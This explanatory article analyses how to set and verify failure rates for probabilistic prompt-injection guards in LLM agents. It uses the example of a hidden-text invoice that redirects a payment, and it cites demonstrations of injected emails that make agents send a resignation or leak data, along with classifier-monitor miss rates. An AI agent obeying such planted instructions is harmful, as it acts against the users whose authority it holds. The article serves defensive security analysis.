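# Acceptable failure rates for probabilistic guards in LLM applications, and why one-in-a-million targets are hard to verify

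## What a guard is and what its failure rate counts

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by continuing the text it is given. Software companies now connect LLMs to mailboxes, bank accounts, code repositories and web browsers, so a model's output can send a message or move money. Much of the text these applications read comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it in the hope that the model will follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers defend against it with guards. A guard is any component meant to stop the application from taking a harmful action. Many guards are themselves learned models, which stop most attacks but miss some.

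A company that wants a guard to protect payments, deletions or private files must decide what failure rate it will accept, then find evidence that the guard meets it. A target such as one failure in a million is ambiguous because engineers use "failure rate" for several quantities, which can differ by orders of magnitude for the same guard.

### How an agent turns text into actions

Applications of this kind are usually called AI agents. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. A tool here is a function in ordinary software, such as "search the mailbox" or "make a payment". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu,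 Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as a model that calls tools in a loop.

The model can only emit text, so a surrounding program, the harness, runs tools for it. The harness gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. If the model's output has the form of a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the text so far and passes all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

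Suppose a bookkeeper gives an assistant access to the firm's mailbox and payment account and asks it to pay this week's invoices. The model requests a mailbox search, the harness runs it, and the model opens the messages. One is from an attacker. It looks like a normal invoice but also contains lines in tiny white type, meant for software to read, that direct the payment to the attacker's account. The harness adds the invoice's full text, including the hidden lines, to the model's context. The model may then request a payment to the genuine supplier or to the attacker. If it requests a payment to the attacker and nothing intervenes, the harness makes the transfer with the bookkeeper's authority, and the attacker has not had to steal a password or touch the firm's machines.

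The hidden lines can have this effect because the model receives everything in one stream. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025) describes the system's inputs as "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes. The model cannot reliably distinguish the bookkeeper's tokens from the attacker's.

SQL injection is a similar flaw in older software, and it has a proper fix. An attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs allow no equivalent, because inside the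 model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can make attacks harder by wrapping outside content in tags or training the model to give the user's instructions priority. But the model processes the tags as text like everything else, and the training doesn't guarantee that it will follow the user's instructions first. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can trick it into misusing.

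Training the model to disregard every instruction it finds in outside content would break the product. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent has to follow the documentation of its tools, which is outside text. They also give the example of an agent that is summarising one entry in a software project's issue tracker, finds that it depends on another entry, and usefully decides to summarise both. An honest invoice, like a fraudulent one, tells its reader to send a sum of money to a stated account. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a harmful injection from a welcome adjustment by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but the wording alone may not reveal either.

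### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious content into the application. In an indirect one, such as the hostile invoice, the attacker places the content in a web page, document, email or tool result that the application later retrieves. The Frontier Model Forum counts both as prompt injection, but simonw uses the term only for mixing trusted and untrusted text, and calls it jailbreaking when people directly trick a model into saying something embarrassing. According to simonw, developers who confuse injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss injection as not their problem.

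The distinction between direct and indirect attacks also affects what a failure rate can mean. A direct attacker sees each reply and can try again at once, and the harm is often the reply itself. An indirect attacker may never learn what happened inside the bookkeeper's assistant, but can reach many assistants with little effort. In the September 2026 system card (a published record of safety tests) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic points out that an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes doesn't need to choose a victim. Every agent that summarises the message is at risk. Payments, deletions and leaks of private data come mostly from indirect injection, because there the agent has privileges that the attacker lacks.

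### Probabilistic guards and deterministic rules

A developer can put a guard at several points in the loop. Trained resistance is built into the model by rewarding it during training for ignoring planted instructions. An input classifier is a separate learned model that inspects incoming content, such as the invoice, before the agent acts on it. An action classifier inspects what the agent proposes to do, such as the transfer, and blocks calls that look dangerous. It may catch the bad payment even if the hidden lines got past the earlier guards, if it has enough context to see that the account is wrong. Anthropic uses both kinds of classifier in its coding product.

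All three guards are probabilistic, meaning that a learned model makes the decision. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a promise such as "we trained the model never to do this" holds only with some probability, which depends on the surrounding context and on the input distribution (how likely each possible input is). The same guard therefore has a different failure rate when the mix of inputs changes. They compare it with the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running stored data as code. Engineers can build on that bit because it works every time. If it worked only 99% of the time, attackers could search for inputs that fall in the other 1% and exploit them. For the same reason, simonw considers 95% a failing grade in web security, even though commercial products advertise that they catch 95% of attacks.

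A deterministic rule is a restriction that ordinary code enforces, with the same verdict whatever the text says. The bookkeeper's firm could have the harness refuse any payment to an account outside its register of approved suppliers, and keep the register where the agent cannot edit it. No wording in an invoice could then get money to an unlisted account, assuming the programmers wrote the check correctly. But the rule covers only what they thought to specify, so an inflated or duplicate bill that names an approved supplier still passes, and a genuine new supplier goes unpaid until somebody updates the register. The Frontier Model Forum recommends deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, but doubts that they can balance security and usefulness well on their own, which is why developers add classifiers.

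Human confirmation has a deterministic part and a probabilistic part. Code can hold every transfer until the bookkeeper approves it, and no injected text will remove the hold. But the bookkeeper may miss a wrong account number, so that part of the safeguard has a failure rate, as a classifier does.

### Five quantities called a failure rate

Testers measure guards by attacking them. They set up scenarios, each with a fixed task, a fixed environment and a goal for the attacker, such as diverting a payment while the agent processes a week's invoices. They make multiple attempts in each scenario. The attack success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

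In a hypothetical test with ten scenarios and ten attempts at each, five of the hundred attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5% however the successes are distributed, but the rate per scenario is 10% if all five fall in the same scenario and 50% if they fall in five different ones.

A third measure, success within k attempts, connects these two. It is the probability that an attacker who gets k attempts at a scenario succeeds at least once, averaged over the scenarios. For the invented test, the estimate is the chance that k of a scenario's ten recorded attempts, drawn at random, include a success, again averaged over the scenarios.

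| Measure | All five successes in one scenario | One success in each of five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 attempt (the rate per attempt) | 5% | 5% |
| Within 3 attempts | 9.2% | 15% |
| Within 10 attempts (the rate per scenario) | 10% | 50% |

The rate per attempt doesn't show whether a guard fails occasionally everywhere or almost always in one place, and the difference is large for an attacker who can choose the place. Someone who knew only the 5% might treat every try as an independent one-in-twenty chance and calculate a 40% chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which is wrong for both columns. Rates per attempt and per scenario also differ in real results. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on tasks in which the agent operates a graphical screen, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but they fell in 2 of the 14 scenarios (14%). A scenario rate also means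 little without the number of attempts per scenario, which was 200 in that test, because more attempts can raise the rate but never lower it.

Even the rate per attempt depends on which attempts testers count. In an earlier set of browser tests, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment and computed the rate over only the attacks that each model encountered. There is a good case for excluding the rest. If the agent never opens the hostile invoice, the attempt doesn't test the guard, and counting it would make the guard look better. If an agent encounters only fifty of a hundred planted attacks and five succeed, the failure rate is 5% over all planted attacks and 10% over those encountered.

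The failure rate also depends on which system the testers measured. A test of the model alone counts a failure whenever the model calls for the bad payment, whereas a test of the whole application counts one only if the payment goes through. Anthropic's products pass some requests to an older model when a separate safety classifier blocks the newer one. In one coding test of Fable 5.1, the older model served 95% of the requests that got a valid response, so the published rate mostly describes the older model.

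So far every rate has assumed an attack. A firm that runs an agent is more likely to care about harm per action in ordinary traffic, where most invoices are honest, or about incidents per year. Both depend on how often attacks arrive:

incidents per year = actions per year × share of actions that meet an attack × failure rate per attack

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 invoices a year, one in a thousand is hostile, and the guard fails against 5% of attacks. The firm can expect ten attacks and half an incident a year, or one bad payment per 20,000 invoices. If attackers send a thousand hostile invoices instead of ten, the expected number of incidents rises to fifty a year, even though the guard hasn't changed. Incidents could also rise without more attacks. In the version of the invented test where one scenario yielded all five successes, half of the attempts at that scenario worked.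 If ten attackers all knew about that scenario and used it, they would cause about five incidents a year, ten times the forecast.

A guard with a "one in a million" failure rate can therefore be rather poor. If only one invoice in 50,000 is hostile, a guard that misses one attack in twenty lets through one bad payment per million invoices. A guard that missed one attack in a million would be 50,000 times better. Only a rate per attack, for a stated kind of attack, measures the guard alone, because rates per action and per year also depend on the guard's surroundings.

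### False alarms

A guard that blocks every payment lets no bad ones through, so its failure rate is zero by any of the five measures, but it is useless because the bookkeeper's invoices go unpaid. A guard's failure rate should therefore be reported with its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs or actions that it blocks. Anthropic reports a similar measure for its models called over-refusal, which is the share of harmless prompts that a model declines to answer.

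A classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate are linked. The classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it blocks. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate invoices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a related case, guards against misuse of the model in areas such as cybersecurity. The company tuned them conservatively to release the model quickly, accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct triggers as well as false alarms, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

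Even a small false-alarm rate adds up when honest traffic far outnumbers hostile traffic. A guard with a 1% false-alarm rate stops about a hundred honest invoices a year out of the firm's 10,000. Roughly ten out of every eleven alarms are false, even if the guard also catches 95% of the ten hostile invoices. If the firm sends blocked payments to the bookkeeper for a decision, the bookkeeper will soon learn that the alarm is usually wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users ignore such prompts or click through them, which leaves only an illusion of oversight. False alarms therefore raise the failure rate when they lead the bookkeeper to approve a hostile invoice that the classifier caught.

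## How rarely a guard would have to fail

The right failure rate for a guard depends on how much harm its operator can accept and how hard attackers try. The operator can calculate a target from the number of incidents it will tolerate or from the point at which attacks stop being profitable. Both calculations can give roughly one failure per million attacks. No regulator or vendor seems to have set that figure as a requirement for prompt injection, so it is only a worked example, and realistic changes to the inputs can change it by a factor of a thousand.

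### Counting incidents

If a large vendor's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 encounters a prompt injection, the agents face 1,000 attacks a day. The expected number of daily incidents is 1,000 times the guard's failure rate per attack.

If an application faces 1,000 attacks a day, a guard that fails against 1% of them lets through ten a day, or 3,650 a year. Lowering the failure rate to one in a million would reduce that to an average of one every 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years.

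The task count and the share of attacks are invented. The 1% is realistic for attacks that nobody has tailored to the target. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that browse the web, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on which of seven models ran the agent. The testers then revised each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task, and success rose to 31% to 95%. The higher rates are for success within 64 attempts, so they can't be used directly in this calculation. But they show how wrong the forecast could be if the vendor measures its guard on stock attacks and then meets attackers who revise theirs.

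Turning the calculation round gives a target:

tolerable failure rate = tolerable incidents per year ÷ attacks per year

The vendor faces 365,000 attacks a year. If it can accept one incident a year, its guard can fail against at most about 2.7 attacks in a million. The bookkeeper's firm receives ten hostile invoices a year. If it can accept one bad payment a decade, its guard can fail against up to 1% of them. A guard that fails far too often for the vendor may therefore be good enough for the firm.

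The vendor and its customers can disagree in the same way. If the 10 million daily tasks come from a million people with ten tasks each, a single user encounters an attack about once every three years. With the 1% guard, that user can expect an incident about once every 270 years and may reasonably not worry, but the vendor still has ten victims a day.

Incidents also differ in cost. An operator that can say how much money it is prepared to lose in a year can use

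tolerable failure rate = annual loss budget ÷ (attacks per year × loss per incident)

The table applies this to the vendor's 365,000 attacks with an invented budget of $1 million a year. The last column shows what happens if the vendor can recover 90% of each loss, for example by getting a bank to recall a payment.

| Loss per incident | Tolerable failure rate, nothing recovered | Tolerable failure rate, 90% recovered |
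|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2.7% | 27% |
| $10,000 | 0.027% | 0.27% |
| $1 million | 0.00027% (2.7 in a million) | 0.0027% (27 in a million) |

Only the last row comes near one in a million. For small refunds, a mediocre guard is enough.

Some actions are much easier to reverse than others. A deleted folder may take an hour to restore from a backup, but losing it without one may ruin a business. Nobody can recall private data once a stranger has copied it. Some harms are also hard to value in money. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser, to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

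A yearly budget makes sense only if the operator can survive a bad year. Suppose a single incident would ruin the vendor, and the vendor wants less than a 1% chance of one in ten years. It will face 3.65 million attacks in that time, so the guard's failure rate must be below three in a billion.

### Making attacks unprofitable

An attacker who wants money will keep trying as long as

attack success rate × prize > cost of an attempt

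If an attempt costs ten cents and the prize is $100,000, the attacker loses money on average only if the guard fails less than once in a million attempts. Against a guard that fails 1% of the time, each ten-cent attempt earns an average of $1,000. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so a firm with a single agent needs as good a guard as a vendor with millions if the prize is the same.

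These inputs are illustrative too, but there is some evidence on the cost. Simon Willison describes a 2026 challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and make it leak a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, which used about $500 of model processing, or about eight cents each. Irarrázaval paid for that processing, and the senders paid almost nothing. Ten cents per attempt is a fair guess for an attacker who rehearses each one on a private copy of the agent, but it is far too high for bulk email. If each message costs a hundredth of a cent, the break-even failure rate for a $100,000 prize drops to one in a billion.

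The attacker may also spend the money once, on research, and then reuse the result. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers wrote to extract employee data through ChatGPT. In tests with one particular user request, it worked half the time. At that rate, an attacker who spent $10,000 developing a comparable attack would make back five times that amount, on average, from a single $100,000 target. Such an attacker cares about the success rate of the best available attack, which may be far from a guard's average over a standard test.

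An operator can also make each attempt more expensive or reduce the prize. OpenAI describes its aim for Atlas partly as raising the cost of exploitation. If an attempt cost $1,000, a guard that fails 1% of the time would be enough to protect the $100,000. For the prize, OpenAI gives the example of customer-service staff, whom customers sometimes trick into giving refunds. Their employers use ordinary software to limit how much they can give away. If the limit is $50 and each attempt costs ten cents, attacks lose money once the guard fails less than 0.2% of the time. In Anthropic's screen-operating tests of Fable 5.1, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is below that rate, at least for the attacks tested.

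The calculation covers attackers who want money, but not someone who only wants to destroy a company's files, or a spy who would make any number of attempts to get one document. It also exposes a weakness in the incident count, which used a fixed rate of attacks per task. If attacks on an agent are profitable, more people will attempt them, and the rate may rise from one task in 10,000 to one in 100. A vendor that improves its guard tenfold but lets its agents handle much larger payments could end up with more incidents than before.

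### Numerical standards in other industries

For decades, engineers in other fields have had to choose tolerable failure rates. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, bases the allowed probability of a failure on its effect.

| Class of failure | Effect on people aboard | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less |
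| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The regulator calls the last level "extremely improbable". Its figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred separate ways to fail catastrophically and divided this allowance equally among them, which gave each one 10⁻⁹ per hour. The method resembles the incident count for agents, in that both start with a tolerable amount of harm and divide it among the occasions for harm.

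The aviation figure is a rate per hour of operation, while one in a million is a rate per attack, so the thousandfold difference between them doesn't mean the aviation standard is stricter. If each of the vendor's 10 million daily tasks takes six minutes, its agents run for a total of one million hours a day. With 1,000 attacks a day, a guard that fails once in a million attacks would allow one incident every 1,000 days. That is one incident per billion hours of operation, the same as the aviation rate.

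Aviation engineers, however, don't have to allow for an attacker. The FAA expects manufacturers to consider external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but explicitly excludes sabotage from that category. Storms don't change in response to an aircraft's design, so past frequencies are a fair guide to future ones. Even so, the FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and it doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. An agent with only one classifier between a hostile email and a catastrophic action would break the single-failure rule, however rarely the classifier failed.

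IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, uses a measure closer to a guard's failure rate, the probability that the system fails when a dangerous condition requires it to act. For systems that rarely have to act, the standard sets four bands. The loosest runs from one failure in ten demands to one in 100, and the strictest from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. A guard that failed once in a million attacks would be ten times better than the best rate in the strictest band. But these probabilities assume no attacker either. They mainly cover random hardware faults, and engineers address software mistakes through strict rules for writing and checking code. A prompt injection is more like a software mistake, because the attacker can trigger it on purpose and repeat it.

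Payment cards attract many attackers, and card companies, banks and shops stay in business despite losing something like several cents to fraud on every hundred dollars spent. This figure is a record of losses, not a design target. Its denominator includes honest spending, so it corresponds to an operator's incident rate rather than a guard's failure rate. It also depends on the industry's ability to reverse transactions, cancel stolen cards and spread losses over many customers.

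US government standards for cryptographic products require that a random guess at a password have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a minute of repeated guessing less than a one-in-100,000 chance. In its documentation, *Understanding FIPS Authentication Methods*, the network equipment maker Juniper calculates that an attacker's best approach is to disconnect after four failures and start again, which allows nine guesses a minute. With 96¹⁰ possible passwords, both probabilities are far below the limits.

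This standard assumes an attacker who guesses at random. Every guess has the same known chance of success, and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. But an attacker whose prompt injection fails can learn from the agent's reply and write a better one.

### Why Willison rejects 99%

Willison (2025) disputes the claim, often made in defence of imperfect guards, that no security measure works every time. He argues that parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers apply them correctly, and that if a programmer forgets one, the mistake can be reported and fixed, which restores full protection. If the defence against SQL injection were only 99% effective, nothing that relies on a relational database would be safe. He considers it reasonable to want complete protection against prompt injection too.

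This argument is strong because a learned guard's failures can't be traced to one line of a program. A developer can eliminate a forgotten query by fixing the line it is in, but no such line accounts for the 1% of attacks that get past the guard. Developers can train the guard on a wording that got through, though David C warns that attackers have infinitely many ways to rephrase.

One objection to requiring 100% is that nobody can achieve it. If David C is right that language models allow no equivalent of the parameterised query, insisting on 100% means keeping these models away from anything valuable. Willison largely accepts that. In his newsletter, he advises users never to let one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, because an attacker could then steal the data.

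The history of SQL injection also complicates the comparison. According to David C, security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when databases had become central to many websites and few site owners had protected them. Even though a perfect fix existed, businesses lived through a decade of breaches before better defaults made the attack rare. David C warns that a similar wave could follow as companies build language models into most applications.

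A 100% guarantee may cover only one kind of failure. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection, but it doesn't stop a thief with a stolen password from making a valid request. Agents can have similarly narrow guarantees. The bookkeeper's register of approved suppliers can block payments to anyone not on the list, but it can't prevent a listed supplier from padding a bill. Willison's standard is therefore attainable for some actions and not for others, and a firm could apply it action by action.

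Willison has come to view the guards more favourably. After Irarrázaval's challenge, he wrote that the laboratories' training seems to make prompt injection much harder. He still wouldn't recommend a production system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach.

### Treating prompt injection as a risk to manage

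In its December 2025 statement on Atlas, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company uses an automated attacker to find new attacks, trains the agent against them, and hopes to reduce the real-world risk over time. It wants users to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". OpenAI is therefore not promising zero failures, since such a colleague can still fall for a good scam.

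David C likewise wants organisations to manage the risk through design and operation, but he adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk. Under both this approach and the loss table, a guard that fails a few per cent of the time is acceptable for an agent that can only issue small refunds, but an agent that can empty an account perhaps shouldn't be deployed.

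Banks and shops already treat fraud as a cost of doing business, which supports this view. A bank that refused every payment it couldn't prove honest would prevent fraud but lose its customers. The bookkeeper's firm was exposed to fake invoices before it had an assistant, so it needs to know whether the savings from using one exceed the losses.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading, and in at least one important respect it is. A scam that fools one person leaves most others unharmed because people differ, but the copies of an agent all run the same model, so an email that fools one will probably fool many. Losses would then arrive in bunches, as they do for insurers when a flood damages a whole town, and a budget based on a quiet year could be useless the day somebody finds a new attack.

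Managing a risk also requires some idea of its size. Banks know their fraud losses from millions of disputed transactions. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the Atlas update had measurably reduced successful injections. Anthropic has published a figure for its own browser agent, but it wrote, in a passage that the software company WorkOS quotes, that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

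It also matters who bears the loss. A cardholder usually gets stolen money back, but no refund would make leaked documents private again. OpenAI's own example of an attack is an email that gets the agent to forward someone's tax documents to a stranger. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check its confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions. This is sensible, but it leaves part of the risk management to the people who know least about the risk.

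### Doing better than a human reviewer

Many guards replace a person who used to approve each action, and a third view is that the guard only has to do better than that person. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic, who said that with the company's guard "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer" for dangers such as prompt injection and data theft.

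The main evidence is a study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve its commands. In auto mode, a classifier instead checks each tool call and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The study compared the classifier with a user who clicks through the prompts.

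Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

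The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. They would also have added little as a second check, since they refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

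The setting was artificial, which could have biased the result in either direction. Testers with nothing of their own to lose may approve more readily than a developer whose database is at stake, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, commissioned the study, and its announcement doesn't give the number of different commands among the 1,053. If there were only a few, the classifier's 116 misses could come from one or two kinds of command that it nearly always allows, and the 11% miss rate would be a poor guide to how it handles others. The study also didn't test prompt injection. The commands were plainly dangerous, and nobody had written them to deceive the classifier.

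Usage data is consistent with inattentive reviewers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, so for those users the alternative to the classifier is no review.

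Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm overall.

The argument for the comparative view is that a safety standard should improve on what people actually do. Someone who rejects the classifier because it misses 11% of dangerous commands, then goes back to a reviewer who misses 86%, is worse off. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous actions would still have gone ahead.

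A guard that misses far fewer attacks than a human reviewer may still miss too many for payments or irreversible deletions. If the imaginary vendor faced 1,000 attacks a day, a guard that missed 11% would allow 110 incidents a day, and a reviewer who missed 86% would allow about 860. Neither rate would be acceptable for an agent that moves large sums. Heavier use could also cancel the improvement, since a classifier that never tires lets people leave agents running for hours. If they gave their agents eight times as many chances to do harm, they would have about as many incidents as before.

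The human average also hides differences in reviewers' habits that matter against attackers. A command that gets past one reviewer may not get past the next, whereas a classifier behaves in much the same way everywhere. Within weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time, according to Willison. Anyone targeted with an attack like that faces a failure rate far above the 11% average.

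For high-stakes actions, a guard should be compared with the checks it would replace, rather than with a tired developer who clicks through prompts. A firm that makes large transfers may have two people approve each one, a limit on the amount and a bank that calls back about unusual payments. A guard that replaces all of these has to fail less often than they do together. The FAA avoids comparisons with human error rates altogether. It doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors, and instead asks manufacturers to show that the crew can reasonably be expected to carry out a task, and to change the task or the system if they can't.

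Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although its own study showed how little reviewers catch. A bookkeeper who approves one large transfer a week, with the supplier's registered account number next to the one on the invoice, has a much easier task than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of the day. The study didn't measure how often such a bookkeeper would miss a wrong number.

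## How many trials it takes to show a very low rate

After choosing a tolerable failure rate, an operator has to test whether its guard meets it. The direct method is to attack the guard many times and count the failures. In the best case, the tester would know how likely every possible attack is and could draw attacks at random from that distribution. Nobody has such a distribution for real attackers, but even with one, a target of one in a million would be hard to verify.

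### The zero-failure bound

If a guard fails against a fraction p of attacks, it stops one random attack with probability 1 − p and n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor guard is therefore unlikely to produce a long clean run. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run of n attacks would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Any higher rate would make the clean run even less likely, so this p is the upper confidence bound at 95%. For small p, taking logarithms of both sides gives a simple rule:

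n ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3.0 million attacks without a failure. For 99% confidence, the tester needs 4.6 million. If one attack gets through, 95% confidence takes 4.7 million attacks, because the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none.

| Attacks in the test | Bound with no failure, 95% | Bound with no failure, 99% | Bound with one failure, 95% |
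|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% | 0.047% |
| 3 million | 1.0 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 1.6 in a million |

Many useful targets are much easier to verify. The bookkeeper's firm can tolerate a 1% failure rate, so it needs to test about 300 attacks without a failure. The vendor with a $1 million loss budget needs about 110 if each incident costs $100, 11,000 if each costs $10,000, and 1.1 million if each costs $1 million. But if a single incident would ruin the vendor, it needs about 1.1 billion.

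The same arithmetic applies to published results. None of the 6,000 emails in Irarrázaval's challenge succeeded. If they had been a random sample of attacks, that result would put the assistant's failure rate below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Anthropic's 2 successes in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 give an upper bound of 0.22%. This is slightly above the 0.2% at which attacks on a $50 refund stop being profitable, so the test doesn't quite show that such attacks would lose money.

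A 95% bound means that a guard worse than the bound would have passed the test at most 5% of the time, not that the guard has a 95% chance of being good enough. A guard with a true failure rate of one in a million attacks also has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail about once in 28 million. A developer must therefore build a guard much better than the standard it wants to demonstrate, or run a longer test that allows some failures.

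### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Testers often run each scenario several times because a model's output varies from run to run. But if the bookkeeper's assistant resists a hostile invoice once, it will probably resist it again, so a second run provides less new information than a different invoice would.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios. At ρ = 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way. If the tester runs each scenario m times, each run is correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the scenario's failure count by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The n runs are then worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

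effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100 scenarios run ten times each without a failure, the bound depends heavily on ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

The middle row is a cautious approximation, since a correlation of 0.5 can arise in several ways, some of which imply a lower bound.

A test with no failures can't show which row applies, because testers estimate ρ from whether failures cluster in particular scenarios. The safe course is to assume ρ = 1 and count scenarios instead of runs. With the 1,024 tasks of *BrowseSafe++*, the bound could then never be lower than 0.29%. With the 14 scenarios in Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1, the bound under the same assumption would have been 19% even if no attempt had succeeded.

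On this cautious count, verifying a target of one in a million requires three million different scenarios. A developer could have a language model write them, but if the model keeps rewording a few dozen tricks, the scenarios are correlated and the effective sample size may be a few dozen.

### Grading errors

Testers must decide whether each attack succeeded, but three million transcripts are too many to read, so they leave the first pass to a program or another language model. Suppose this grader wrongly reports a success in one harmless run out of 10,000. Over three million runs, it will raise about 300 false alarms, which take people 50 hours to check at ten minutes each. If the testers skip this check, even a perfect guard will appear to fail about once in 10,000 attacks, a hundred times the one-in-a-million target.

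Missed failures are more dangerous because they look like clean runs. If the grader recognises only a share d of real failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). A grader that catches 80% would raise a bound of one in a million to 1.25 in a million, which hardly matters. It is more serious if the grader never recognises some type of failure, such as private data hidden in the web address of an image, because the test provides no evidence about that type no matter how long it runs.

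Testers can check a grader by giving it known failures. If it catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate is below 1% for failures like those. Ordinary code can grade payments by comparing the account that received the money with the one that should have. Leaks are harder to grade, because a model can reveal a secret in a paraphrase or in pieces.

### Cost and model updates

Each attempt in Irarrázaval's challenge cost about eight cents, so 3 million attempts would cost about $250,000. If each takes six minutes, running them one after another would take 34 years, but a thousand copies working in parallel would finish in under two weeks. A large vendor could afford this. The vendor that needs 1.1 billion attempts would pay around $90 million. Writing the scenarios could cost more than the computing, because a person who wrote one every ten minutes would need about 250 working years to write 3 million.

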